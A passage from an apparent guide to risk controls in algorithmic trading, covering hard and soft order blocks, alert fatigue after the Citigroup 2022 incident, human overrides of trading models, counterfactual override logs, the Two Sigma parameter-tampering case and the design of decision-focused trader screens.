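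This is compatible with ESMA's position on hard blocks if the firm, not the trader, makes the exception. ESMA says a trader should not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. It also refers to Article 15(6) and expects firms to put the procedure in writing. A colleague's informal approval does not satisfy either text.

Suppose a fund has a hard limit of €20 million per order. A client invests a large sum, and the fund wants to buy €30 million of a share priced at €40. The procedure could work like this:

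1. The system rejects the order, and the trader requests an exception, giving the share, the direction, the size and the reason.
2. A risk manager recalculates the value using a price from another source, compares the order with the share's daily volume and asks the portfolio manager whether the size is right.
3. The designated individual authorises the trade.
4. The system lets through a purchase of up to 750,000 of those shares within the next 30 minutes. All other limits stay in force, including those on price.
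5. The permission expires once the trader has used it or the time is up, and the system records who approved it and why.

The fund never changes the €20 million limit. If staff raised it to €30 million for the afternoon, every other order that day could use the higher limit, and somebody would have to remember to lower it again.

The number of exceptions helps show whether a limit is suitable. If the fund makes one every week, the circumstances are not exceptional, and risk and compliance staff should review the limit.

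### Why people click through warnings

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many that did not matter. Citigroup had evidence of it 18 months before the incident. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed the same pop-up while sending a $12.5 million basket. The warning concerned price limits and was correct, because a software update had mistakenly applied the limits for clients' orders to the firm's own orders. The firm's loss was minor. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Linklaters suggests that the screen may have trained traders to dismiss it.

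Engineers have long tried to limit the number of alarms in factories and power plants. The American standard ANSI/ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), uses the word alarm only for a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. As a guide, it gives about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage over time. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood. PTE presented 711 messages at once, which would have taken almost 24 minutes to read at two seconds each.

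Medicine provides the best figures on how often people override warnings. Software that doctors use to prescribe drugs warns them about allergies, interactions and unusual doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts.

Many of those overrides are sensible. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 53%. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney-function alerts at almost the same rate (77% and 78%), but the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney-function overrides.

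A trading firm therefore learns little from an override rate alone. It also has to sample the overridden orders and find out how many were mistakes. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of PTE's soft blocks were appropriate.

### How many warnings are true

Like automatic triggers, soft blocks mostly produce false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a desk sends 10,000 baskets a year and ten of them contain a serious error in size. A soft block catches nine of the ten, but also warns about 10% of the correct baskets. The share of true warnings is:

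9 / (9 + 999) = 0.9%

Traders on this desk see about four false warnings every working day and a true one about every six weeks, so ignoring every warning quickly becomes a habit.

If the firm raises the threshold so that the soft block warns about only eight errors and 0.2% of the correct baskets, the share of true warnings rises to 8 / (8 + 20), or 29%. The number of errors that traders stop also depends on how many warnings they read. The reading rates in the table are invented.

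| | Sensitive soft block | Selective soft block |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors that trigger a warning | 9 | 8 |
| Correct baskets that trigger a warning | 999 | 20 |
| Share of true warnings | 0.9% | 29% |
| Share of warnings that traders read | 20% | 90% |
| Errors that traders stop | 1.8 | 7.2 |

The selective block detects fewer errors than the sensitive one but stops four times as many. It would still be better with a much smaller change in traders' behaviour. If they read 20% of the sensitive block's warnings, the selective block is better if they read more than 22.5% of its warnings.

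The calculation counts warnings per basket, but PTE issued several hundred for one basket. Nearly all had the same cause, so the extra messages added almost no information and made it harder to find the one warning about the total.

### Redesigning the pop-up

On 2 May 2022, a basket-level hard block in PTE would have rejected the basket and shown the reason, with no warning for the trader to override. Each part of the old pop-up could change as follows.

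| Part of the pop-up | On 2 May 2022 | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Trade Limit Warning" | "Basket rejected: sale of $444 billion" |
| Total value | Last of 711 lines, with no figure | First line, added up from the orders |
| Comparison | None for the total | "111 times the $4 billion limit" |
| What the trader entered | Not part of the warning | "58,000,000 units at $7,684.40 each" |
| Warnings about single orders | One line for each breach, 18 visible | One line for each type of limit, with a count and the worst case |
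| Hard and soft blocks | Mixed in one list | Hard blocks first, under their own heading |
| Effect of a hard block on one order | PTE cancels that order and sends the others | PTE holds the whole basket |
| Buttons | "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all" | "Correct the basket" and "Request an exception" |

Holding back the whole basket would have been enough to prevent the incident. The 58 orders that broke hard limits were strong evidence that the other 291 were wrong too. Sending only part of a basket also makes little sense when the basket is a hedge, because the remaining shares may no longer track the index. A firm might still allow a partial basket when a single order fails for a harmless reason, such as a closed exchange.

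The confirmation box showed the correct value of the remaining orders, $196 billion, and the trader still clicked "OK". People easily confirm a figure without reading it when they think they already know it, so another box with the same button would probably have made no difference.

A more reliable check asks the trader for the figure before showing it. Take the basket of $3.84 billion that should have been $500,000. It is below the hard limit, so PTE would open a soft warning:

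- "This basket is above the desk's warning limit."
- "Type the total value you want to sell, in dollars."
- If the trader types 500,000: "The basket you entered is worth $3.84 billion. Correct it before sending."

PTE would release the basket only if the two values agreed to within, say, 5%. ESMA similarly suggests having the trader enter the order's details again, but it matters which detail. Asking for the value in dollars tests what the trader intends, whereas a trader who has confused units with dollars could type the same number into the same wrong field again.

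This check takes several seconds, which is reasonable for the 28 warnings a year from the selective soft block. If traders had to do it for the 1,008 warnings a year from the sensitive block, they would soon look for a way round the check, perhaps by copying the figure from another part of the screen.

### Limits that go out of date

CitiSmart suspended trading in a share if its price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, the desk that later covered the monitoring raised this threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years. On 2 May 2022, CitiSmart suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold, and Citigroup restored it within four days.

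Raising the threshold in March 2020 was probably sensible. If a share typically moves by 2% a day, a 5% threshold is 2.5 times the typical move. If the typical move rises to 6%, the equivalent threshold is 15%. But if the threshold stays at 15% after the typical move falls back to 2%, it is 7.5 times the typical move and will rarely trigger.

A limit loosened during a volatile period can stay loose after markets calm down. A firm could avoid this by defining the threshold as two and a half times the typical daily move over the previous month, so that it falls as daily moves shrink. The calculation should leave out the current day, since a faulty algorithm could otherwise loosen its own limit by moving the price, and the threshold needs a fixed maximum. A simpler solution is to give every temporary change an expiry date, after which the old limit returns unless risk staff approve an extension.

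Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders also made about 985 changes to the maximum size in a system that quoted prices to clients, without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 were increases, but any of those could have weakened the control. In January 2021, staff switched off some duplicate checks in the firm's order router, and a bug also disabled the control that stopped repeated orders. Four months later, the router sent an exchange more than a million orders for one share, at about 600 a second, and the exchange noticed before Citigroup did.

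Firms can prevent unauthorised changes by denying traders permission to raise limits. Finding a limit that is too loose or has stopped working is harder, because it produces no warnings. ESMA expects firms to collect statistics on how often each control triggers, to document with figures why they chose each limit, and to test controls again after a major change in market conditions. If a control has not triggered for a year, its owner should test it with an order it ought to reject.

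### When a hard block stops a good trade

Traders rightly object that hard blocks will sometimes stop legitimate large trades. The delay can be expensive if prices are moving or the trade is an urgent hedge.

A medical trial suggests both the benefits and the risks of making a warning hard to override. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, tested an alert that was very difficult to override. It appeared when a doctor ordered a blood thinner and an antibiotic that are dangerous together. Doctors who received it dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% under normal practice. But four patients received necessary treatment late because the alert could not be overridden quickly enough, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

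Delaying a trade often costs less than it seems. Suppose the fund waits ten minutes for permission to buy €30 million of a share that typically moves by 2% a day. In that time the price would typically move by about 0.28%, or €84,000. The move is about as likely to help the fund as to hurt it, so the average cost is close to zero unless the fund is trying to buy while the price is already rising.

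A firm can compare the cost of these delays with the losses that the block prevents. Suppose 12 legitimate baskets a year exceed a desk's hard limit, and each exception costs $20,000 in staff time and worse prices, for a total of $240,000 a year. If the limit prevents one $48 million loss every 20 years, it saves an average of $2.4 million a year. The desk would need more than 120 exceptions a year for the limit to cost more than it saved. Including any fine or harm to other investors that the limit prevented would raise that threshold.

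The objection is stronger for urgent hedges, where the firm is exposed while it waits. If a block holds up a $500 million hedge and the market moves 1% against the firm, the loss is $5 million. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping somebody available to authorise exceptions whenever the desk is trading, including on public holidays. It can also let the trader immediately send the part of the hedge that is within the limit, as long as that part is added to the running total and the rest waits for approval. When the desk knows about a large trade in advance, such as one that follows a scheduled index change, staff can complete the exception procedure the day before.

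## Letting people change or reject a model's trades

A trading model can work as its designers intended and still propose a trade that an experienced trader thinks is foolish, even when no limit has triggered and there is no reason for an emergency stop. The firm has to decide in advance whether the trader may reject, shrink or replace the trade, and it needs a way to find out whether such changes make money.

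### What a person can add

Discretion is useful when the person knows something that the model does not. Take the fund whose model rates a share as cheap and proposes to buy 200,000 of them at €40. A portfolio manager might have one of these reasons to object:

- **News:** The company's main factory burnt down an hour ago, and the model reads only prices and quarterly accounts.
- **A changed market:** The model learned from ten years of falling interest rates, and rates have begun to rise.
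- **Bad data:** The company has split each share into two, so the price has halved from €80 to €40. The model missed the split and treats the fall as a bargain.

The case for letting people override a model is strongest when its data is bad, because a person can often be almost certain of the mistake. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, cites pricing algorithms that nobody was monitoring, which priced a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at £0.01, costing some small sellers up to £100,000.

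People also have faults that a model does not. They may judge the same trade differently on different days. They tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains (loss aversion), so they may reject a risky trade that is worth making. They also react to recent losses, which are usually weak evidence of whether a model still works. If a model makes money on 52% of days and each day is independent of the last, it will average about three runs of five or more losing days in a 250-day trading year, so a manager who switches it off after every such run is reacting mostly to chance.

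### What companies found when they measured it

The largest body of evidence comes from companies that forecast demand for their products. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In each, planners could adjust a computer's forecast. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests the planners were too optimistic.

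In an earlier, more detailed working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, the same researchers (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) compared the computer's forecast with the final one at three manufacturers and a retailer, after trimming the most extreme errors.

| Adjustments | Average error before | Average error after | Made in the wrong direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
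| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments look better by the median error, which fell from 20.2% to 17.6%. A minority of badly exaggerated increases therefore caused much of the loss in accuracy. A third of the manufacturers' adjustments that followed a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction, so the planners had not simply acted too early.

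The size of an adjustment roughly indicated how much the planners knew. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward adjustments were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. At the retailer, only 36% of the smaller upward adjustments were in the right direction, which is worse than chance. But a forecast that merely repeated the retailer's sales from the last period was more accurate than both the computer's forecasts and the planners'. A firm should check that its model beats a trivial rule before it asks whether people improve on the model.

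*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured profit rather than forecast accuracy at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced them for mature and declining products. A likely reason is that new products have little sales history, so the merchants' knowledge is more useful.

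The closest parallel to a trading desk is probably Zalando, the European online fashion retailer, where an algorithm sets prices by default and category managers can override them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments there. The researchers blocked overrides on randomly chosen groups of products and did not tell the managers.

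The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. It included only the half of the overrides that the researchers expected to do worst, based on the difference in predicted profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. That last percentage is probably so large because the discounted products were earning little profit to begin with.

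The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked both good and bad overrides. Among products that the managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change by a statistically significant amount. The effect on profit differed greatly between overrides. Blocking the half with the better predictions reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to increase it, although that increase could be due to chance.

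Zalando's managers knew about fashion trends that the algorithm did not account for, but they could only lower prices, and they had to offer the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could set a different one for each. Part of the harm therefore came from the crude override rather than the managers' judgement. A trader who can only switch a model on or off has a similar problem.

### Trusting the model too little or too much

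People make two opposite mistakes with a model's advice. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a model that does better than the person would. Automation bias means accepting what an automated system proposes without enough checking.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Watching the algorithm work made people less willing to use it, even when they saw it outperform the human. Traders see their model's mistakes every day, so they seem likely to react the same way.

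However, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and cites the widespread use of software for choosing routes, films and investments. This finding is compatible with algorithm aversion if people start out trusting an algorithm and turn against it once they have seen it fail.

The broadest evidence on how people and AI perform together comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

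Everything depended on which was better. When the person was, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was, adding the person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
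| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If so, a firm should be most reluctant to give final say to traders whom the model outperforms. But the results varied widely between experiments, and many of the participants were students or online workers, not professionals. Average accuracy is also of little use in judging whether a person might prevent a rare disaster.

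Either of the two mistakes can easily be the more expensive one. In an invented example, a model proposes 1,000 trades a year, of which 20 rest on bad data. Those 20 lose €20,000 each, and the other 980 earn an average of €2,000 each. Three traders each reject a different set of these trades.

| Trader | Trades rejected | Of which flawed | Losses avoided | Profits given up | Net value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
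| Deferential | 10 | 4 | €80,000 | €12,000 | +€68,000 |
| Distrustful | 300 | 16 | €320,000 | €568,000 | −€248,000 |
| Selective | 40 | 14 | €280,000 | €52,000 | +€228,000 |

The distrustful trader catches the most flawed trades but still loses the firm money. If the firm responds by making every rejection difficult, it may turn this trader into the deferential one, who lets 16 flawed trades through. Constant reminders that the model can be wrong would make traders more distrustful. Under the earlier stopping rule, rejecting a trade is worthwhile when the probability of a flaw exceeds about 9%, so the firm has to help traders identify the trades above that threshold.

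One option is to ask the trader for a decision only when something has happened that the model cannot detect, such as a share split, a company announcement or a missing price. The other trades go ahead without approval, so the trader has time to examine these few. The trader should have to give a reason for either accepting or rejecting them, because if only one choice required a reason, the other would take less effort. The screen also affects how much people rely on a model.

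Experiments give limited support for dividing the work this way. Only three experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' sample gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those, the combination did slightly better than either alone (effect size 0.22), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### How far the results apply to trading

These findings come mostly from shops, factories and laboratories, and may not apply to trading. A fashion buyer's knowledge of a trend can stay useful for weeks, but when a trader hears news, other traders have often heard it too, and the price may already reflect it. If it does, the news is a poor reason to override a model, even if the model's inputs did not include it.

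Traders also get worse feedback than the planners and merchants. The result of a single trade depends mostly on chance, so a trader can make bad overrides for years and mainly remember the ones that worked out. This makes it harder to learn when to trust the model, which is a reason to expect traders to do worse.

A trading firm can measure the effect of an override more easily than Zalando could. Zalando needed an experiment to learn how its products would have sold at the algorithm's prices, because it could not observe sales at prices it did not charge. A fund that rejects a small purchase can look up how the share performed afterwards.

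The pattern most likely to carry over to trading seems to be that people help where the data are thin or wrong and do harm where the model has plenty of relevant history. That would be a reason to let people override the model on a newly listed share, for instance, and a reason not to on a share it has traded successfully for ten years. A trading firm should not rely on the exact percentages.

### Five forms of discretion

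"The trader can override the model" can mean several things. For the €8 million purchase, the main options are:

| Form | What the person may do | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto only | Reject the purchase | The person can recognise a bad trade but not design a better one | Approval can become a habit |
| Bounded adjustment | Buy between 150,000 and 250,000 shares | Traders would otherwise avoid the model | It permits the small changes that often do harm |
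| Change of inputs | Correct the share split and run the model again | A fact is wrong or missing | A mistaken correction affects every trade that uses it |
| Reduced size | Halve all of the model's trades | The market has changed and nobody knows whether the model still works | It is tempting after ordinary losses |
| Full discretion | Replace the purchase with any trade within the firm's limits | The model has little relevant history and the person has a proven record | The model may become irrelevant |

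Correcting an input is usually better than correcting a trade. If the model missed a share split, vetoing today's purchase leaves the wrong price in the data, and the model will probably propose the same purchase tomorrow. Correcting the price fixes both problems and lets the model recalculate whether the share is still cheap. But the person must be correcting a fact. Someone who raises next year's earnings forecast until the model recommends buying is exercising full discretion over the trade.

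Letting people adjust a model's output within limits is the best-supported way to get them to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst and the same colleagues, reports that people choosing between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and performed better as a result. The preference held even when the experimenters severely restricted the changes.

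This seems to conflict with the evidence from the four companies, where small adjustments often made forecasts worse and large ones tended to help. A limit of 25% in either direction allows the small adjustments and forbids the large ones. Both findings can be right, and small adjustments may be worth allowing if traders would otherwise ignore the model. A firm that can require its traders to use the model gains little from allowing small adjustments. It might do better to forbid them and allow large ones with a good reason and a second person's approval.

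Reducing the size of a model's trades makes sense when an operator is unsure whether the market has changed. If a model earns €10,000 a day while it works and loses €30,000 a day once it stops working, halving its trades costs €5,000 a day in the first case and saves €15,000 in the second. The cut is worthwhile if the probability that the model has stopped working exceeds 25%. Above that threshold, these figures favour switching the model off entirely, but a smaller position keeps producing live evidence about the model at half the risk and avoids the cost of closing everything and buying it back.

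A firm can also reasonably let one person reduce a trade but require two to increase it. A trader who doubles the model's purchase exposes the firm to more loss, and the planners' upward adjustments went more badly wrong than their downward ones. Hedges are an exception, because reducing a hedge adds risk. The hard and soft blocks still apply to both increases and reductions.

Whatever the form, the system should ask for a reason before anybody knows the result, and should give the override an expiry time. The record could be as short as this:

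- **Change:** reject purchase of 200,000 shares.
- **Reason:** bad data, because the model missed a two-for-one share split.
- **Evidence:** notice from the exchange.
- **Expires:** when the data team corrects the price, or at 6 p.m. today.

The expiry time keeps the override from staying in force after the reason for it has passed, as with a temporary change to a limit. A manager who wants to extend the override has to justify it again, preferably to a colleague who had no part in the original decision.

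Huelden and colleagues' results suggest adding a gate that predicts which overrides will do badly and blocks them. Zalando's prediction came from the company's own forecasting tools, and relying on the fund's own model in the same way would be dangerous in trading. If the model rates a share as a bargain because it missed a stock split, it will predict that vetoing the trade would forfeit a profit, and the gate will block the veto. The gate should therefore allow any override that reduces risk in response to bad data. It is better suited to overrides based on an opinion about the market.

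### Keeping a counterfactual log

A counterfactual log records what the system would have done had nobody intervened. It allows the firm to put a value on each override:

value of override = result with the override − result without it

Suppose the model proposes buying 200,000 shares at €40 and the trader cuts the order to 100,000. The firm has decided in advance to judge such trades after three days, when the price is €39.80. The fund has lost €20,000 and would have lost €40,000 on the full order, so the override saved €20,000, or 0.25% of the €8 million the model proposed to spend.

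The firm has to choose the three days beforehand, because a trader who can pick the date can make almost any override look good. The result without the override should also include trading costs. Buying another 100,000 shares might have pushed up the price the fund paid, and a log that ignores this makes the model's trade look better than it would have been.

The override also has a longer-lasting effect because it changes the model's later decisions. After the trader's cut, the model works from a position of only 100,000 shares and may propose to buy more the next day. To see what would have happened without the override, the firm has to run a second copy of the model that makes only simulated trades and works from the full 200,000.

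The system should automatically log overrides, including those the trader later withdraws, and a random sample of the trades that nobody changed. A log of overrides alone can reveal algorithm aversion, but it misses automation bias, which appears in the flawed trades that people let through.

### How many overrides it takes to know

Most firms will make too few overrides to detect a modest gain. Imagine that a desk has logged 200 overrides with an average value of 0.01% and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary, of 0.40%. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, is:

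0.40% / √200 = 0.028%

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, runs from about −0.045% to +0.065%, so the gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If each override concerned an €8 million trade and the desk made 200 overrides a year, they could be losing about €0.7 million a year or earning about €1 million.

For the interval to exclude zero with the same average and spread, the desk would need:

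(1.96 × 0.40 / 0.01)² ≈ 6,100 overrides

At 200 a year, that would take about 31 years. Even this is an underestimate, because if the true gain were 0.01%, luck would leave the measured average too low to confirm the gain about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the desk would need about 12,500 overrides.

The number of overrides needed falls with the square of the average effect, so larger effects need far fewer. A desk whose overrides lose 0.10% each could establish this after about 62 overrides. The log is therefore much more useful for identifying a trader who does serious harm than for proving that a good one adds a little.

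The firm also needs fewer overrides if it reduces the noise in the results. If subtracting the whole market's movement from each result cuts the standard deviation from 0.40% to 0.20%, the firm needs only a quarter as many overrides, or about 1,500.

The evidence can be weaker than it looks when several overrides come from one decision, as when a manager vetoes ten bank shares in one morning because of a single rumour. If the 200 overrides came in 20 batches of ten, and the results within each batch had a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 36 independent overrides. The standard error would rise from 0.028% to 0.066%.

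Dividing the log by reason is useful, but it makes false discoveries more likely. If a firm tests ten separate groups of overrides that have no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 95% level is about 40%. Naming the two or three groups of interest before testing is safer.

Averages are also a poor way to judge overrides when disasters are rare. If 199 overrides lose 0.01% each and one prevents a loss of 5%, the average is a gain of about 0.015%, but only because of that one override. The firm should keep corrections of bad data separate from overrides based on opinions about the market. It can judge most corrections individually, without statistics, by checking whether the data were wrong.

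If a firm cannot prove that overrides based on market opinions improve results, a sensible default is to allow few of them and make exceptions only for people or situations with good evidence behind them. Discretion takes staff time even when its average value is zero. Showing traders their results is unlikely to be enough to stop harmful overrides. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though the screen showed that the changes were costing them money.

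### Two Sigma: discretion without a gate

At Two Sigma, a US investment firm that trades largely by computer model, staff could change a model without overriding any individual trade. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against the firm over its models' parameters, the stored numbers that determine how a model turns data into a forecast. According to Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*, many employees had unrestricted access to a database of some models' parameters. Staff had warned about this, but the firm waited four years to deal with it.

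Between 2021 and 2023, one Two Sigma employee made dozens of unauthorised changes that affected 14 live models, according to Carlton Fields' *Builder of investment models deviates from blueprint*. Some clients lost about $165 million, and others made unintended gains of more than $400 million. Two Sigma repaid the losses and agreed to $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

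In September 2025 the SEC also charged the former employee, Jian Wu. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he secretly changed his models so that they in effect copied other models at the firm, then presented their forecasts as unique. Copying matters because a firm combines models partly so that their errors cancel out. If one of ten equally weighted models starts to copy another, the copied forecast counts for 20% of the decision instead of 10%, and the firm takes larger positions on it than it meant to.

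Prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case. According to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC criminal actions have not gone away* (2025), the indictment alleges that the scheme inflated Wu's pay for one year to about $23 million, and that once the firm discovered his changes, he made more to hide the earlier ones. Wu had denied responsibility for the losses in a 2023 court filing, blaming weak controls and saying that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges.

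If Wu's account of common practice is right, the firm had no easy way to tell misconduct from ordinary work. An approval step would have separated the two. A researcher would propose new parameters, someone with no stake in the researcher's pay would approve them, and the live system would load only the approved version. A program that compared the live parameters with the approved ones every night might have found the first change within a day. A second program could check whether two supposedly different models had begun to make the same forecasts. These checks are reliable only if the researcher cannot edit the records they use.

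A counterfactual log alone might have been misleading. The unintended gains exceeded the losses by more than $235 million, so a log that combined all clients' results would have shown the changes as a success. But the clients who lost money had no share in the others' gains, and none of them had agreed to a strategy that one employee could rewrite.

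## Choosing what the screen shows

A person supervising a trading algorithm can let it continue, reduce its trading size, pause it, use the kill switch or reject one of its trades. The screen is useful if it helps them choose between these actions. A panel that a model's developers built for their own use can easily show raw model output instead, such as scores, probabilities and feature weights (how strongly each input pushed the forecast up or down). The trader then still has to work out what to do.

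A firm can avoid this by listing the possible actions first and then asking what could change the choice between them.

| Choice | Information that could change it |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject a trade | Expected result after costs, wrong or missing inputs, news the model has not read |
| Continue or reduce | How often the model's recent forecasts came true, position size against the limit |
| Continue or pause | Positions that match no order, growth in exposure, late data |
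| Pause one algorithm or use the kill switch | Other algorithms that share the fault, hedges that a wider stop would interrupt |

Weather forecasters have received similar advice. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told atmospheric scientists that 61 models of a storm's track did not help his organisation: "We need less data and more decision-level information."

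### What a piece of information is worth

Information is decision-relevant if it could change which action the person should take. Its value is:

value of information = expected result of choosing after seeing the signal − best expected result without it

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition to study people who work with AI. Information has no value for a decision when none of the signals it could give would change the action. In the paper's example, someone loses 100 points by getting caught in the rain without an umbrella and 50 by carrying one on a dry day, so taking the umbrella is better once the chance of rain exceeds one third. If a forecast always gives a chance between 40% and 80%, the person should take the umbrella every time, and the forecast has no value for this decision.

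The formula assumes an ideal user who draws the right conclusion from every signal, so it gives an upper bound on the information's value. Someone who misreads a signal can do worse than they would without it.

### When a 57% chance of a rise is too low

In an invented example, the fund is considering buying €8 million of a share and selling it a few minutes later. Its model gives a 57% chance that the price will rise. The price typically moves by 0.08% in either direction, and buying and selling costs 0.015% in total. Before costs, the expected gain is:

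0.57 × 0.08% − 0.43 × 0.08% = 0.0112%

After costs the fund expects to lose 0.0038%, or €304, so it should not trade. The probability at which it would break even is:

½ + cost / (2 × size of move) = ½ + 0.015 / 0.16 ≈ 59.4%

Now suppose the model gives a 62% chance in 20% of its forecasts, 57% in 30%, 43% in 30% and 38% in 20%, and that these probabilities are accurate. The fund can only buy or do nothing. Without the model it would do nothing and earn nothing. With the model it should buy only at 62%, which earns an average of €336 per purchase, so the model's information is worth about €67 per forecast. If the forecasts never went above 57%, they would be worth nothing for this trade, however accurate they were.

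A trader who buys whenever the chance exceeds 50% would also buy at 57% and lose an average of €24 per forecast. The model is the same, but the trader compares its output with the wrong threshold. The table shows how a redesigned panel could prevent this.

| | Raw panel | Redesigned panel |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "P(up) = 0.57, score = 0.28" | "57% chance of a rise. You need 59.4%." |
| Expected result | Not shown | "Buying loses €304 on average: €896 gain, €1,200 costs" |
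| Possible results | Not shown | "Gain €5,200 if the price rises, lose €7,600 if it falls" |
| Reasons | "Order imbalance +0.41, momentum +0.22, spread −0.35" | One click away |
| Size | "Quantity 200,000" | "Would raise the position to €14 million of a €20 million limit" |
| Data | "Timestamp 10:14:06.212" | "Prices 0.2 seconds old. No news feed for 14 minutes." |
| Model validity | "Model version 4.2" | "Last 500 forecasts near 57%: the price rose 56% of the time. Volatility is within the range the model was trained on." |
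| Actions | "Accept" and "Reject" | "Skip: no cost. Buy half: lose €152 on average. Buy all: lose €304 on average." |

The panel has to keep its assumptions up to date. If the typical move doubled to 0.16%, the break-even probability would fall to 54.7% and the same forecast would justify buying, with an expected profit of €592. The panel could also show which changes would reverse its conclusion, such as costs falling below 0.0112% with the typical move unchanged.

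The probability must also be calibrated, meaning that events the model gives a 57% chance happen about 57% of the time. Neural networks are often badly calibrated. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in a language model and corrected its confidence scores before showing them to anyone. If the fund's model gave a 62% chance of a rise but the share rose only 58% of the time, a purchase that appeared to earn €336 on average would lose €176.

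### What the trader already knows

Information is less useful to someone who already has it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a theoretical paper from 2026, calls the extra benefit to a particular person the marginal value of the AI's information. A model can be useful to a novice but almost no use to an expert who already has the same information. A more accurate model may not help the expert either, if it improves only on points the expert already understands.

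Repeating what the trader already knows can also do harm. Suppose a trader reads a company's results and judges that its share has a 57% chance of rising, and the model, using the same results, also gives 57%. If the trader treats the forecast as independent confirmation, the chance appears to be about 64%, which is above the 59.4% needed to justify buying. This mistake, known as correlation neglect, makes an expected loss of €304 look like a profit of about €560. A line such as "This forecast already includes today's results" would help the trader avoid it.

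Guo and colleagues tested whether a screen could direct people to what they were missing. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Everybody saw six features of each house, but the researchers disguised two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could not interpret them. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people understood. The researchers made the two AIs about equally accurate by adding noise to the first one's inputs.

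Some people saw only the prediction. Others also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted price, calculated with a common method called SHAP. A third group saw the SHAP figures with highlights on the features that gave the AI information people lacked. For the AI with all six features, the average percentage error fell by:

- 5.96 percentage points with the prediction alone.
- 5.88 points with the SHAP figures.
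- 6.94 points with the figures and highlights.

The ordinary explanation brought no measurable improvement, while the highlights improved the result by about one percentage point. With the AI that used only familiar features, the highlighted display reduced the error by 5.31 points, less than that AI's average of 5.96 across all three displays. Highlights therefore seem to help when the AI has information the person lacks. The experiment gave the AI this advantage by design, so the result is a proof of concept.

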